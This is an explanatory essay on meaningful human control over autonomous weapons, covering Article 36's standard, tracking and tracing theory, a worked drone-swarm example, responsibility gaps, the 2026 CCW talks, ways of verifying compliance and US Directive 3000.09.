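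The same article describes a chain of AI systems that collects all the warning data, analyses it and gives the president a confident recommendation to launch. A person is technically in the loop because the president makes the decision, but the president has no other information to base it on. Scharre suggests instead training a system to look for reasons an alarm might be false, such as a training tape or a research rocket. Leaders would still need some information that hadn't passed through the same software, as Petrov had when he called the radar operators.

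## What would make human control over a weapon meaningful?

A president who orders a nuclear launch based only on the output of a single AI system has formal control, but lacks what campaigners call "meaningful human control". This standard requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Few governments would object to that in principle, but it is hard to turn into rules because the same weapon can meet the standard in one place and fail it a few kilometres away.

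### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence document said that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors would take only a small technical step, and would be legal if the software properly assessed the laws of war. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing.

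It proposed three requirements for every individual attack. The people responsible must have information about the target area, the reason for choosing each target and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, to show control that isn't meaningful. It also discussed sensor-fused weapons, such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell, which search a small area for something like the heat of a tank's engine and strike the first match. A tractor or school bus might match too. The commander controls the weapon mostly by choosing a small area and a short time, so that he can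 know what else is there.

The words "individual attacks" matter because the laws of war require people who plan or decide on an attack to check the target, weigh the harm to civilians and call it off if something is wrong. Article 36 (2016) worried that autonomous weapons would stretch the meaning of "an attack". If a commander could call a week of strikes across a province one attack, a single legal judgement would cover hundreds of strikes, including some that would be unlawful on their own.

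Many people who adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" dropped the two words that specified what humans should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the phrase could then mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A thorough design review might count as control over a weapon system, but it wouldn't show whether a particular strike was justified.

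### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out the best-known theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for what they do, which requires that a person's way of deciding respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may fail to help an injured stranger in the street despite seeing why they should, so we blame them less.

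Applied to weapons, the part about reasons becomes a condition called tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons, or the facts behind them, change. If children walked into the target area, for example, the system would have to detect them and the attack would have to stop.

A good test record can't fully show what a weapon has learned to target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photos of wolves from photos of huskies, apparently without error. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, and would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A drone that hit only tanks in trials might similarly have learned to attack any large object in a muddy field.

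The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Suppose programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that officers will decide when to use it, while the officers accept responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

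Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Similarly, a commander might exercise control before launch. The scholar Roorda thinks that following NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss this view, agree that control need not come at the last moment but doubt that procedures can guarantee it. Among other things, a commander would have to judge whether the weapon could obey the law in that place, whether anyone could switch it off and whether the enemy could hack it. *Meaningful human command*, a 2023 chapter, explores advance control directives, which would set out a commander's instructions before anyone deploys the weapon. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) points out that tracing also becomes harder when many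 people and subsystems contribute to the result.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that an attack is lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime meets both if the weapon does what he wants, and he is still guilty of the crime.

### Fifty drones and a school bus

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) suggests rules about what operators understand, how predictable and easy to interrupt the technology is, and where, when and against what it operates. The rules include no numerical thresholds, so an example helps.

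Suppose an army sends out 50 drones for two hours to strike military vehicles in a square ten kilometres on each side. Each drone identifies vehicles by itself and attacks once, without human approval. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) described plans for a similar American munition, LOCAAS, that could search about 85 square kilometres, nearly the whole square.

Each drone has two square kilometres to search, which takes ten minutes if it flies at 60 kilometres an hour and sees a strip 200 metres wide. The rest of the two hours is mainly useful for attacking vehicles that arrive later, which no person has seen.

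Now suppose 30 military vehicles are parked in the square and the software recognises them all. There are also 100 civilian vehicles in the square at any moment, and each takes 15 minutes to drive through, so about 800 pass through in two hours. The software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In the first 15 minutes, the drones would attack the 30 military vehicles and two civilian ones. If the remaining 18 drones kept checking traffic for the rest of the two hours, they would attack 14 more vehicles, all of them civilian, because no military vehicles would be left. The share of wrong targets would rise from 6% to 35%, even though the software's accuracy had not changed.

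Traffic would probably stop after the first explosions, so 14 is a pessimistic figure. But a 15-minute limit would prevent all those later mistakes without better software. So would a rule that the drones must stop after 30 attacks until someone makes a new decision.

| Requirement | Likely to fail | More likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything with a hot engine | One type of armoured vehicle that looks unlike civilian traffic |
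| Area | The whole square, including villages | A stretch of forest road where scouts have just seen a convoy |
| Duration | Two hours | Fifteen minutes |
| Number of attacks | Up to 50 | Up to 30, then a new decision |
| Predictability | Tests in another season or landscape | Tests in similar terrain, weather and jamming |
| Time and information | One supervisor with a list of alerts | Several supervisors with live video and recent maps |
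| Ability to abort | Drones carry on if the link fails | Drones disarm soon after the link fails |
| Responsibility | No one knows the error rate | A named commander knows it and accepts responsibility |

No single limit in square kilometres would work as a rule. Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land. In an empty desert, human control over the 50 drones might be meaningful even if they were given the whole square and a full hour. A commander could also change the surroundings, for instance by waiting until the road is closed to civilians.

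Requiring a person to approve each target would help only if that person had time to examine it. With 32 targets in 15 minutes, one supervisor would have about 28 seconds for each, while four supervisors dividing the targets would have almost two minutes for each. Experiments on human approval suggest that supervisors would also need evidence independent of the software to catch its mistakes.

The ability to abort is the hardest requirement to meet. If the drones keep attacking after jamming cuts the link, nobody can call them off. If they disarm at once, an enemy with a jammer can defeat the attack, and the army may have bought autonomous drones to resist jamming. As a compromise, a drone that loses its link could continue for a few minutes inside a small area that someone had just inspected. Sensor-fused shells work in roughly this way, and no one can recall those either. Tight limits on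 place and time can therefore make up for some loss of contact, but not for two hours over inhabited land, where a school bus may arrive long after anyone last checked.

### Who is responsible for the bus?

If the drones did destroy a school bus, someone should have to answer for it, but Sparrow argues that nobody could justly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned about its limits, and they can't predict what a machine that learns from experience will do. The commander sent it but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that matters morally. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can be responsible for each death, because otherwise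 we treat our enemies "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

His argument doesn't apply directly to the 50 drones, because he compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, whose users accept responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. In his account, a responsibility gap arises when a machine acts for reasons of its own. But blaming the commander can be unfair even when the weapon is much simpler, as with the Patriot officer who launched a missile unintentionally.

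Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that there is a responsibility gap, using Sparrow's analogy with child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for what they did. It is negligent to give a deadly task to a person or machine that isn't competent to do it.

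Simpson and Müller do accept that sometimes nobody may be to *blame*. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be no one's fault. Regulators could set a similar tolerance for weapons. If they allowed a type of drone to hit one wrong target in every 100, the strike on the bus wouldn't show whether the drones met that standard, just as one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria drug is too dangerous. Regulators would need records of many strikes. For Simpson and Müller, the main moral question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

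Their reply works well against the claim that a machine's autonomy excuses the people who send it. The comparison with bridges is less reassuring, because people who live near a bridge usually benefit from it, while the children on the bus gain nothing from the drones. Armies also often fail to find out whom they have killed, so they may not know whether a weapon is within its tolerance.

Moral responsibility may not lead to a conviction either. Human Rights Watch argues that courts would struggle to hold operators criminally liable when a machine the operators can't understand acts unpredictably. *Warfare* responds that today's weapons are still tools, so whoever chose to use one is a better candidate for blame than the weapon. That seems right if the commander knew about the 2% error rate. If the manufacturer hid it, the commander who signed the order would mainly be a scapegoat.

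Oimann (2023) writes in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* that philosophers still disagree about whether responsibility gaps are a new problem and whether anyone can solve them. Peter Königs thinks that the gaps exist but needn't trouble us, a position that *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls incoherent. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace part of the disagreement to much older disputes about what responsibility is.

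### The case against the standard

Critics often complain that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments agreed on the details, and that it chose the word to start that discussion. This is a fair answer, since laws often rely on words such as "reasonable". But courts define those words by deciding cases, and few military strikes ever reach a court. Engineers also need a more definite standard, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) tries to turn tracking and tracing into properties they can build into a system.

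Armies may settle what "meaningful" human control is through practice while diplomats are still discussing the wording. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* cites a count of at least 154 weapon systems with autonomous features that support targeting. One of them, Russia's S-400 air defence system, can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once. If governments treat the way crews already supervise such systems as normal, that supervision may come to count as meaningful control.

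A strict version of the standard could also forbid defences that save lives. In Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes five levels of control proposed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses one. At the third, the program picks one target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has only a limited time to veto the program's choice, and at the lowest, the program attacks without human involvement. Sharkey accepts only the highest level and possibly the second.

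A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fails that test. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, so a crew that had to choose each target might be killed before it could decide. Even an officer who carefully approves a single target proposed by software would fail the test.

Looser versions avoid this problem. A warship's crew can decide in advance to let the gun fire, for the next few minutes, at fast objects coming straight at the ship. Few civilian objects behave like that, and the crew can watch the surrounding airspace. The exception should depend on those conditions rather than on whether a weapon is called "defensive", since the Patriot system was defending troops when it shot down two friendly jets.

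The roboticist Ronald Arkin raises a deeper objection. In Simpson and Müller's summary, he thinks using autonomous weapons is justified if fewer people die than when humans do the fighting. Soldiers kill civilians out of panic, exhaustion or revenge. Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon official, said of military robots in 2005, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." A robot at a checkpoint could let a suspicious car come close and risk its own destruction instead of shooting a family that had misunderstood a signal. Machines might also make crimes easier to expose, because they could log everything, provided that their owners didn't delete the logs. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines wouldn't report a comrade who had harmed an innocent person.

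Suchman doubts that machines can obey the law at all. The law defines civilians mainly as people who aren't combatants, which programmers can't translate into a rule for recognising them. This argument is weaker against modern AI, which learns categories from examples rather than written definitions. But a camera may not show whether a man with a rifle is guarding his goats or a command post, however good the software is. Suchman also borrows the computer scientist David Parnas's point that tests can show that a program follows its specifications without showing that those specifications suit the situation it will face.

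Arkin's case is strongest for mistakes caused by fear, as at a checkpoint. It is much weaker for mistakes caused by bad information, since a machine using the same outdated files could also have targeted the school in Minab.

An army could get some of the benefit of automation without giving up human control by building weapons that will not fire at a marked ambulance, even when a person orders it. But if realistic trials showed that machines working alone killed half as many civilians as machines with human supervisors, defenders of meaningful human control would have to explain why having a responsible person is worth the extra deaths. Sparrow's answer is that we owe it to the people we kill, but that would be difficult to say to the families of people who would have survived if the machines had worked alone.

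### Control over the decision to fight

All these tests begin after someone has decided to go to war, which Suchman argues is too late. She thinks everyone in whose name a government fights needs meaningful control, and that such control may mean refusing to use a weapon at all if the war is illegal.

Her main example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American memo asking for help spying on UN delegates. The US wanted information to help it win support for a Security Council resolution backing the war. The Observer published the story on 2 March, and huge numbers of people protested around the world, but the invasion went ahead. Britain charged Gun with breaking its secrecy law, then dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legality in court.

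Better supervision of individual weapons would not have prevented the Iraq War. The US Congress and the British House of Commons both voted for it, partly because of false claims about Iraq's weapons. Legislators, like a supervisor watching 50 drones, can approve something without having the information to judge it.

Suchman also wants countries to dismantle the institutions that profit from war, a much larger political aim that people needn't share to accept her point about democratic control. There is also a practical reason to keep institutional oversight separate from the standard for individual attacks. A military lawyer can check whether drones have a 15-minute limit, but can't certify that a public debate was honest. If one phrase had to cover both, a government could answer questions about an illegal war by describing how carefully its operators chose their targets.

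## What international rules have been proposed, and why are none binding?

Most of the rules governments have discussed deal with individual attacks. The best-supported proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the rest. Halfway through a UN conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference ended without committing to one, because it could decide only by consensus and several military powers objected. The supporters could write their own treaty, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

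### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. In the ICRC's version, one ban covers weapons whose users can't anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. For example, if a drone's software kept learning during a mission, the commander might not know what it would attack by the end.

The ICRC's other proposed ban would prohibit countries from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also warns that police might use these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that criminals and armed groups might get hold of them.

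Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank is much more likely to remain a lawful target than a civilian bus, which can become one while it carries soldiers but may be back on its normal route by the time a weapon finds it.

Under these rules a ship could still use its Phalanx gun against missiles, and a Harpy could still attack military radars. A drone that searched for soldiers by itself would be illegal, but a pilot could still mark a soldier and let terminal guidance steer the drone to the target. Using the Russian drone that experts believe was looking for a propane tank in Zaporizhzhia would have broken the rule on targets. The ban on targeting people would not protect the crew of a military tank, because the weapon's target profile would represent the vehicle.

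The ICRC's proposed ban covers the use of autonomous weapons against people, where mistakes are most likely. A camera can distinguish a tank from a bus far more reliably than it can distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who isn't. An army short of soldiers might object that the ban would make these weapons useless against infantry, which is often what it most needs to stop, and that is a real military disadvantage.

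### What the experts agreed in September 2026

CCW countries set up their group of government experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told the group to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" and to leave open what kind of instrument it would be, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore draft rules without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding.

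The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) warns that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any country could reopen a passage that had seemed settled. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

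The draft from July 2026 required human judgement and control, and spelled out what that meant. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists four parts:

- A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, so that a person could assess whether its use was legal and ethical.
- Commanders would limit the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of attacks.
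- Only a person could change the weapon's targets or mission.
- People would be able to deactivate the weapon.

These limits closely resemble the ones that would have protected the school bus from the 50 drones. But the text the group adopted on 4 September was weaker. Brazil said the text had lost every reference to making weapons predictable and reliable, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control. France's list of missing elements included limits on a weapon changing its own mission.

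| Rule | ICRC's proposal | July draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Yes | Yes | No clear ban, according to Brazil |
| Ban weapons triggered by people | Yes | No | No |
| Allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Yes | No, though earlier drafts did | No |
| Require human judgement and control | Yes | Yes, with detailed measures | Yes, with less detail |
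| Require predictable and reliable weapons | Yes | Yes | No, according to Brazil |

The adopted text still contains more than a definition, including measures on accountability. In den Bosch said it also requires control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. However, Italy described the control as "exercised directly or indirectly". Indirect control could mean that a commander chose a small area and a short time, or only that someone approved the software a year earlier.

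None of this is law. According to a United Nations transcript, before the group adopted the text, Turkey stated for the record that the elements created no new obligations and that references to control didn't require people to control a weapon directly and constantly. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

### The November conference

The experts recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse their text and decide what to do next. By then, over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate based on the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Only 42 had joined a statement saying so a year earlier. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

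Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. In September, Russia had said that it supported human control but that each country should decide what form that control took.

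The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It had praised the September text but said experts needed more time, for instance to work out when a country should review a weapon again after modifying it. The question is reasonable, especially for drones whose software changes every few weeks, but countries could have studied it during treaty negotiations.

China's public position committed it to little. In September it welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not say whether the result should be binding. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned, adding an off switch would be enough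 to exempt it, and the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy.

European governments disagreed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that wanted negotiations. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and optional parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the US, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules.

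Negotiators announced a compromise on 21 November. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028, but the decision doesn't say whether that instrument will be legally binding. According to a Brazilian diplomat, supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", ABC News reported. The new task goes slightly further than the old one, since the experts must now work on an instrument and not only on its elements. But any country can reject the result in 2028. These weapons can also change a lot in two years. AI guidance was rare on Ukraine's drones in 2024 and common by 2026.

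### Ways around the consensus rule

The CCW decides by consensus, so a decision passes only if none of its 128 member countries objects. Russia alone can block an agreement that the other 127 support. The consensus rule also helps explain why Russia, China and the US take part at all. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the expert group is one of the few places where major powers still discuss arms control. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries most able to build these weapons stayed out.

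Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members, if it includes at least 18, call a conference on a new protocol. The 66 members that said they were ready to negotiate would be just enough. But under Article 8, countries must adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the original convention, which was by consensus, so opponents could still try to block it at the end of the conference.

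The UN General Assembly offers another route because it can decide by a two-thirds majority, which is 129 votes if all 193 members vote. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging CCW countries to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

These resolutions don't bind anyone, but the Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty. It did so with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a separate conference. A government's vote for a general resolution doesn't reliably show that it would join a treaty, because some governments that vote for talks may be unwilling to give up a weapon.

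Countries could also leave the UN process, as they did with landmines. In 1996 CCW members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not ban them. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate a ban, and 122 signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the US has barely used such mines since 1991. It did supply some to Ukraine in 2024. A treaty may therefore influence countries outside it by making a weapon disreputable.

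That influence has limits. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an invasion. Autonomous weapons would be harder to give up than landmines, since armies expect them to keep improving. A treaty without the major powers might still persuade some middle-sized countries not to build or export autonomous weapons. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September that separate talks could split the effort, but that warning will be less convincing if the CCW fails again in 2028.

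### Voluntary promises

Some governments have tried to agree on good behaviour without making it law. In 2023 the US launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military AI. Countries that endorse it promise to review whether their systems are legal, test them, train operators to recognise automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, published that November, left this out.

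International summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023. Governments, companies and researchers take part, but SIPRI notes that REAIM has no authority to make law. The US and China both supported the statement from The Hague. About 60 countries supported the one from Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the US nor China did. A single country can't block voluntary statements like these, but they don't guarantee that military powers will join.

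After Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, the US and Chinese governments both published accounts affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No signed treaty or inspections back this position. It also covers only the decision itself, so either country could still let AI shape nearly everything its leader knew about an apparent attack.

The November 2026 meeting between Xi and Donald Trump in Shenzhen is less well documented. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. China's account included a broader phrase about keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a text nobody can tell whether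 "involved" means approving each target or choosing a threshold once a year.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that new rules are unnecessary because the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and it expects these weapons to make compliance easier. That the laws already apply is hard to dispute. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser who wants a treaty, told NPR that the commander remains responsible for ensuring that force is used lawfully.

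But existing law leaves many questions open. It forbids indiscriminate attacks but doesn't specify whether 50 drones may search a square for two hours or only 15 minutes. Military lawyers could disagree in good faith, and each army would follow its own lawyers' reading. Austria fears that countries will develop a "myriad of national approaches". A treaty could settle some of these questions before armies buy the weapons and get used to their own answers.

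Countries also aren't all bound by the same treaties. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to check whether new weapons are legal, but Turkey and the US haven't joined that protocol. Turkey said in September that the experts' text on legal reviews applied to each country only as far as its own obligations went.

The adopted text no longer clearly bans weapons whose effects people can't anticipate or limit, although the ICRC considers that ban part of the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Some governments may have accepted the principle but disliked the wording. Still, the dispute makes it harder to argue that existing law is clear enough, because if everyone agreed on what the law requires, writing it down should have been easy.

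New rules on autonomous weapons would also fail to cover some of the worst failures. The law already protected the school in Minab. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to the strike, because the US used ordinary cruise missiles. SIPRI noted that an earlier draft of the experts' definition left out decision-support systems.

The adopted definition may be slightly broader. Sari notes in EJIL: Talk! that if it covers equipment that could merely supply data for an attack, countries might have to review the legality of a sensor or a data-processing program as they would a missile. He thinks it is unclear whether countries intended this. If they didn't, they may try to narrow the definition before 2028.

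### Checking a software setting

Even if every major power signed a treaty, it would be hard to tell who was obeying it, because an army may be able to make a drone autonomous just by changing its software.

Researchers have no test for AI equivalent to those nuclear inspectors have used. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that such checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm. Researchers can examine parts of a neural network, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

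Inspecting the code would help only briefly, since an army could load a different program after the inspectors left. Governments also guard their code, partly because an enemy who knew how a drone recognised tanks could learn to hide its own. Turkey insisted that the experts' report not require countries to share source code or training data.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the attacks instead, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. It would compute a short code, called a hash, from the record and give only the hash to an international body. Nobody can work out the record from the hash, but changing even one letter of the record would produce a different hash. If investigators later questioned an attack, the army could show them the record, and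 they could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

Suppose an army deposits hashes for 1,000 attacks and inspectors ask to see 50 records chosen at random. If 100 of the attacks had no human approval, the chance that the sample would include none of them is less than 1%. If only ten had no approval, the sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The method is therefore much better at detecting unapproved attacks when they are common than when they are rare.

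It also depends on the army recording every attack. A government could omit autonomous attacks, though wreckage or video might reveal an attack with no matching hash. A record could show that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator had thought about the decision. Armies at war may refuse to share their sensor footage, even years later. A drone that loses its link before attacking can't transmit its record.

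A ban on targeting people might be easier to enforce than a general requirement of human control. Investigators who recover a drone may find code that lists people among its targets, just as experts found a list of objects in the Zaporizhzhia case. It would be harder to prove that an operator had enough time to think. However, encryption would stop many investigators from reading the code.

Countries sometimes keep to a ban without inspections. In 1995 CCW members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, with no system for checking compliance, and armies haven't adopted such weapons. But blinding lasers offered most armies little they couldn't do in other ways. Autonomy helps a drone hit its target even when its signals are jammed, so countries would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons.

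Smaller steps could build some trust before a treaty exists. In September, the US suggested that countries voluntarily describe how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* discusses similar Cold War measures, which reduced risks through openness without limiting anyone's weapons. If a country described its tests and its rules for when it loses contact with a drone, others could compare that description with how the drone behaves. The country could still lie, but others might discover the lie by examining a wrecked drone.

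### Who gives the orders

Almost all these proposals regulate how an army attacks rather than who commands it. A president could put 100,000 drones under the control of a dozen loyal officers and still follow the ICRC's rules, provided the drones attacked only military objects within tight limits. The July draft called for a "responsible chain of command", but that phrase leaves open how many people should be in the chain and whether a legislature or court could stop them.

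The proposed ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people comes closest to limiting a ruler's power at home. A ruler whose army had never developed such weapons would still need human operators to attack a crowd, and some of them might refuse.

A protocol to the CCW would be poorly suited to protecting protesters, because the convention applies to wars and not to riots or other internal disturbances. A ban on developing the weapons could still help, since the government wouldn't have them when the protests began. SIPRI notes that many people want a forum that can also consider human rights, which the CCW talks have largely left aside, and the General Assembly could do that. But remotely piloted drones would remain legal under the two-tier approach, so a ruler who could find a few hundred obedient pilots would have little reason to break the ban.

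## What limits do national policy and AI suppliers place on automated weapons?

Without a treaty, most limits on a country's automated weapons are ones its own government chose and can change. In the United States, the main one is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to add limits by refusing two military uses of its model Claude. The government responded by trying to cut the company off, and courts disagree about whether the government acted lawfully.

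### How Directive 3000.09 works

The directive supports its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with conditions that make this judgment easier. The weapon must work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from an operator.

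That last condition would keep the 50 drones inside their ten-kilometre square, but a commander could still choose a square full of villages and give the drones two hours there. The law of war might prevent that, but the directive itself mainly ensures that the weapon does what the commander wants.

Most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the plans for testing. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials check the test results, the training, the legal review, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended.

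Several kinds of weapon don't need these approvals. The table applies the rules to some typical cases.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun on a crewed ship, firing at missiles | No | It defends people from a sudden attack by hitting objects |
| Supervised gun protecting an uncrewed boat from drones | No | The exemption also covers deployed uncrewed vehicles |
| Drone whose operator picks every target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
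| Loitering munition that hunts radars by itself | Yes | It attacks instead of defending |
| Sentry gun that picks out people | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only equipment as targets |
| Landmine | Directive doesn't apply | It excludes mines |
| Software that proposes targets | Directive doesn't apply | The software isn't a weapon |

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews for other weapons, but the testing requirement still applies.

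A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. This rule is hard to apply to drones whose software changes every few weeks. Suppose each of 50 updates changes a random 1% of a drone's targeting decisions. No single update looks substantial, but together they would change about 39% of the decisions (1 − 0.99^50). The Department of Defense requires testing after such changes, which would catch some problems, but the three officials would review the drone again only if somebody decided that the changes together were substantial.

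The reviewers and the members of the working group that advises them all work for the Pentagon. Their review is still useful institutional oversight, because an under secretary who will have to defend a weapon has reason to ask whether it works. But a defense secretary who wants the weapon can pressure the reviewers, or rewrite the directive without a vote. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Those laws give legislators information but not the power to block a particular weapon, which they can do only by refusing to fund it.

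### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

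The deadline was 3 September, but no new version of the directive seems to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version it hasn't released. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules may be secret. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

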